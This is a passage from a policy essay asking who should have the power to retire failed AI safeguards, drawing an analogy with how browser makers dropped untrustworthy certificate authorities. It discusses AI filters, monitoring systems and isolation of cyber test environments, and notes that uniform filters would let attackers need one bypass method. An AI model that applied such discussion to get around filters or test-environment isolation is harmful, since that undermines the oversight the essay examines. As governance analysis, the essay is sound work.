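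CAs also pay their own auditors, and some of those auditors did poor work. But a browser maker could read a CA's audit, reject it and stop trusting the CA. An AI developer chooses its evaluator, receives the report and decides what to do about it. If METR or Apollo declared a safeguard inadequate, the developer might well replace it out of embarrassment, but other developers could keep using it.

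### Should anyone have this power?

The best argument for a common enforcer is the one Sleevi made about competition among CAs, that a shared deadline removes each company's reason to wait for the others. Those at risk also often have no say in the safeguards. Hugging Face could not choose how OpenAI isolated its tests, just as a bank could not protect itself from a careless CA.

One argument against enforcement is that nobody yet knows enough to do it well. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. He preferred that companies try out rough commitments, notice the problems and revise them. The incidents of 2026 have made some of the risks he called speculative much less speculative, but his point about methods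 still has force. Browser makers knew that SHA-256 was better than SHA-1, whereas a regulator that banned one kind of AI filter might push every developer towards another with an undiscovered flaw. Attackers would then need only one method to get past all of them.

Karnofsky's approach works less well once a fault is known. Companies learn from trying things out only if they drop what fails, and some failed safeguards in this period stayed in use after people had pointed out their faults. A power to retire failed safeguards could still leave developers free to experiment with new ones.

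The other objections concern who would hold the power. The WoSign decision depended on a few people at four companies, with no independent appeal. In AI, the companies with the most technical control also compete with one another, so a developer or cloud company that could declare safeguards obsolete might favour the kind it sells. A public authority would have fewer commercial interests but would face more political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Similar pressure might lead the AI Office to be lenient with a large American developer.

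An official who can reject a safeguard for being too weak might someday reject one for being too strict, for example because it stops a model from helping the government. The power to reject safeguards will also pass to later governments. American policy may soon change, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly over concerns about AI and data centres.

Limiting the power to facts an inspector can check would partly address this. An authority could require every developer and contractor to verify before each cyber test that the environment has no unintended route to the internet, set one date for all of them to comply, and publish its evidence when it acted against anyone. A company could contest a finding about a network connection in court much more easily than a finding that its model was unsafe. But this rule would not cover most filters and monitoring systems,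 whose faults people still have to argue about case by case.
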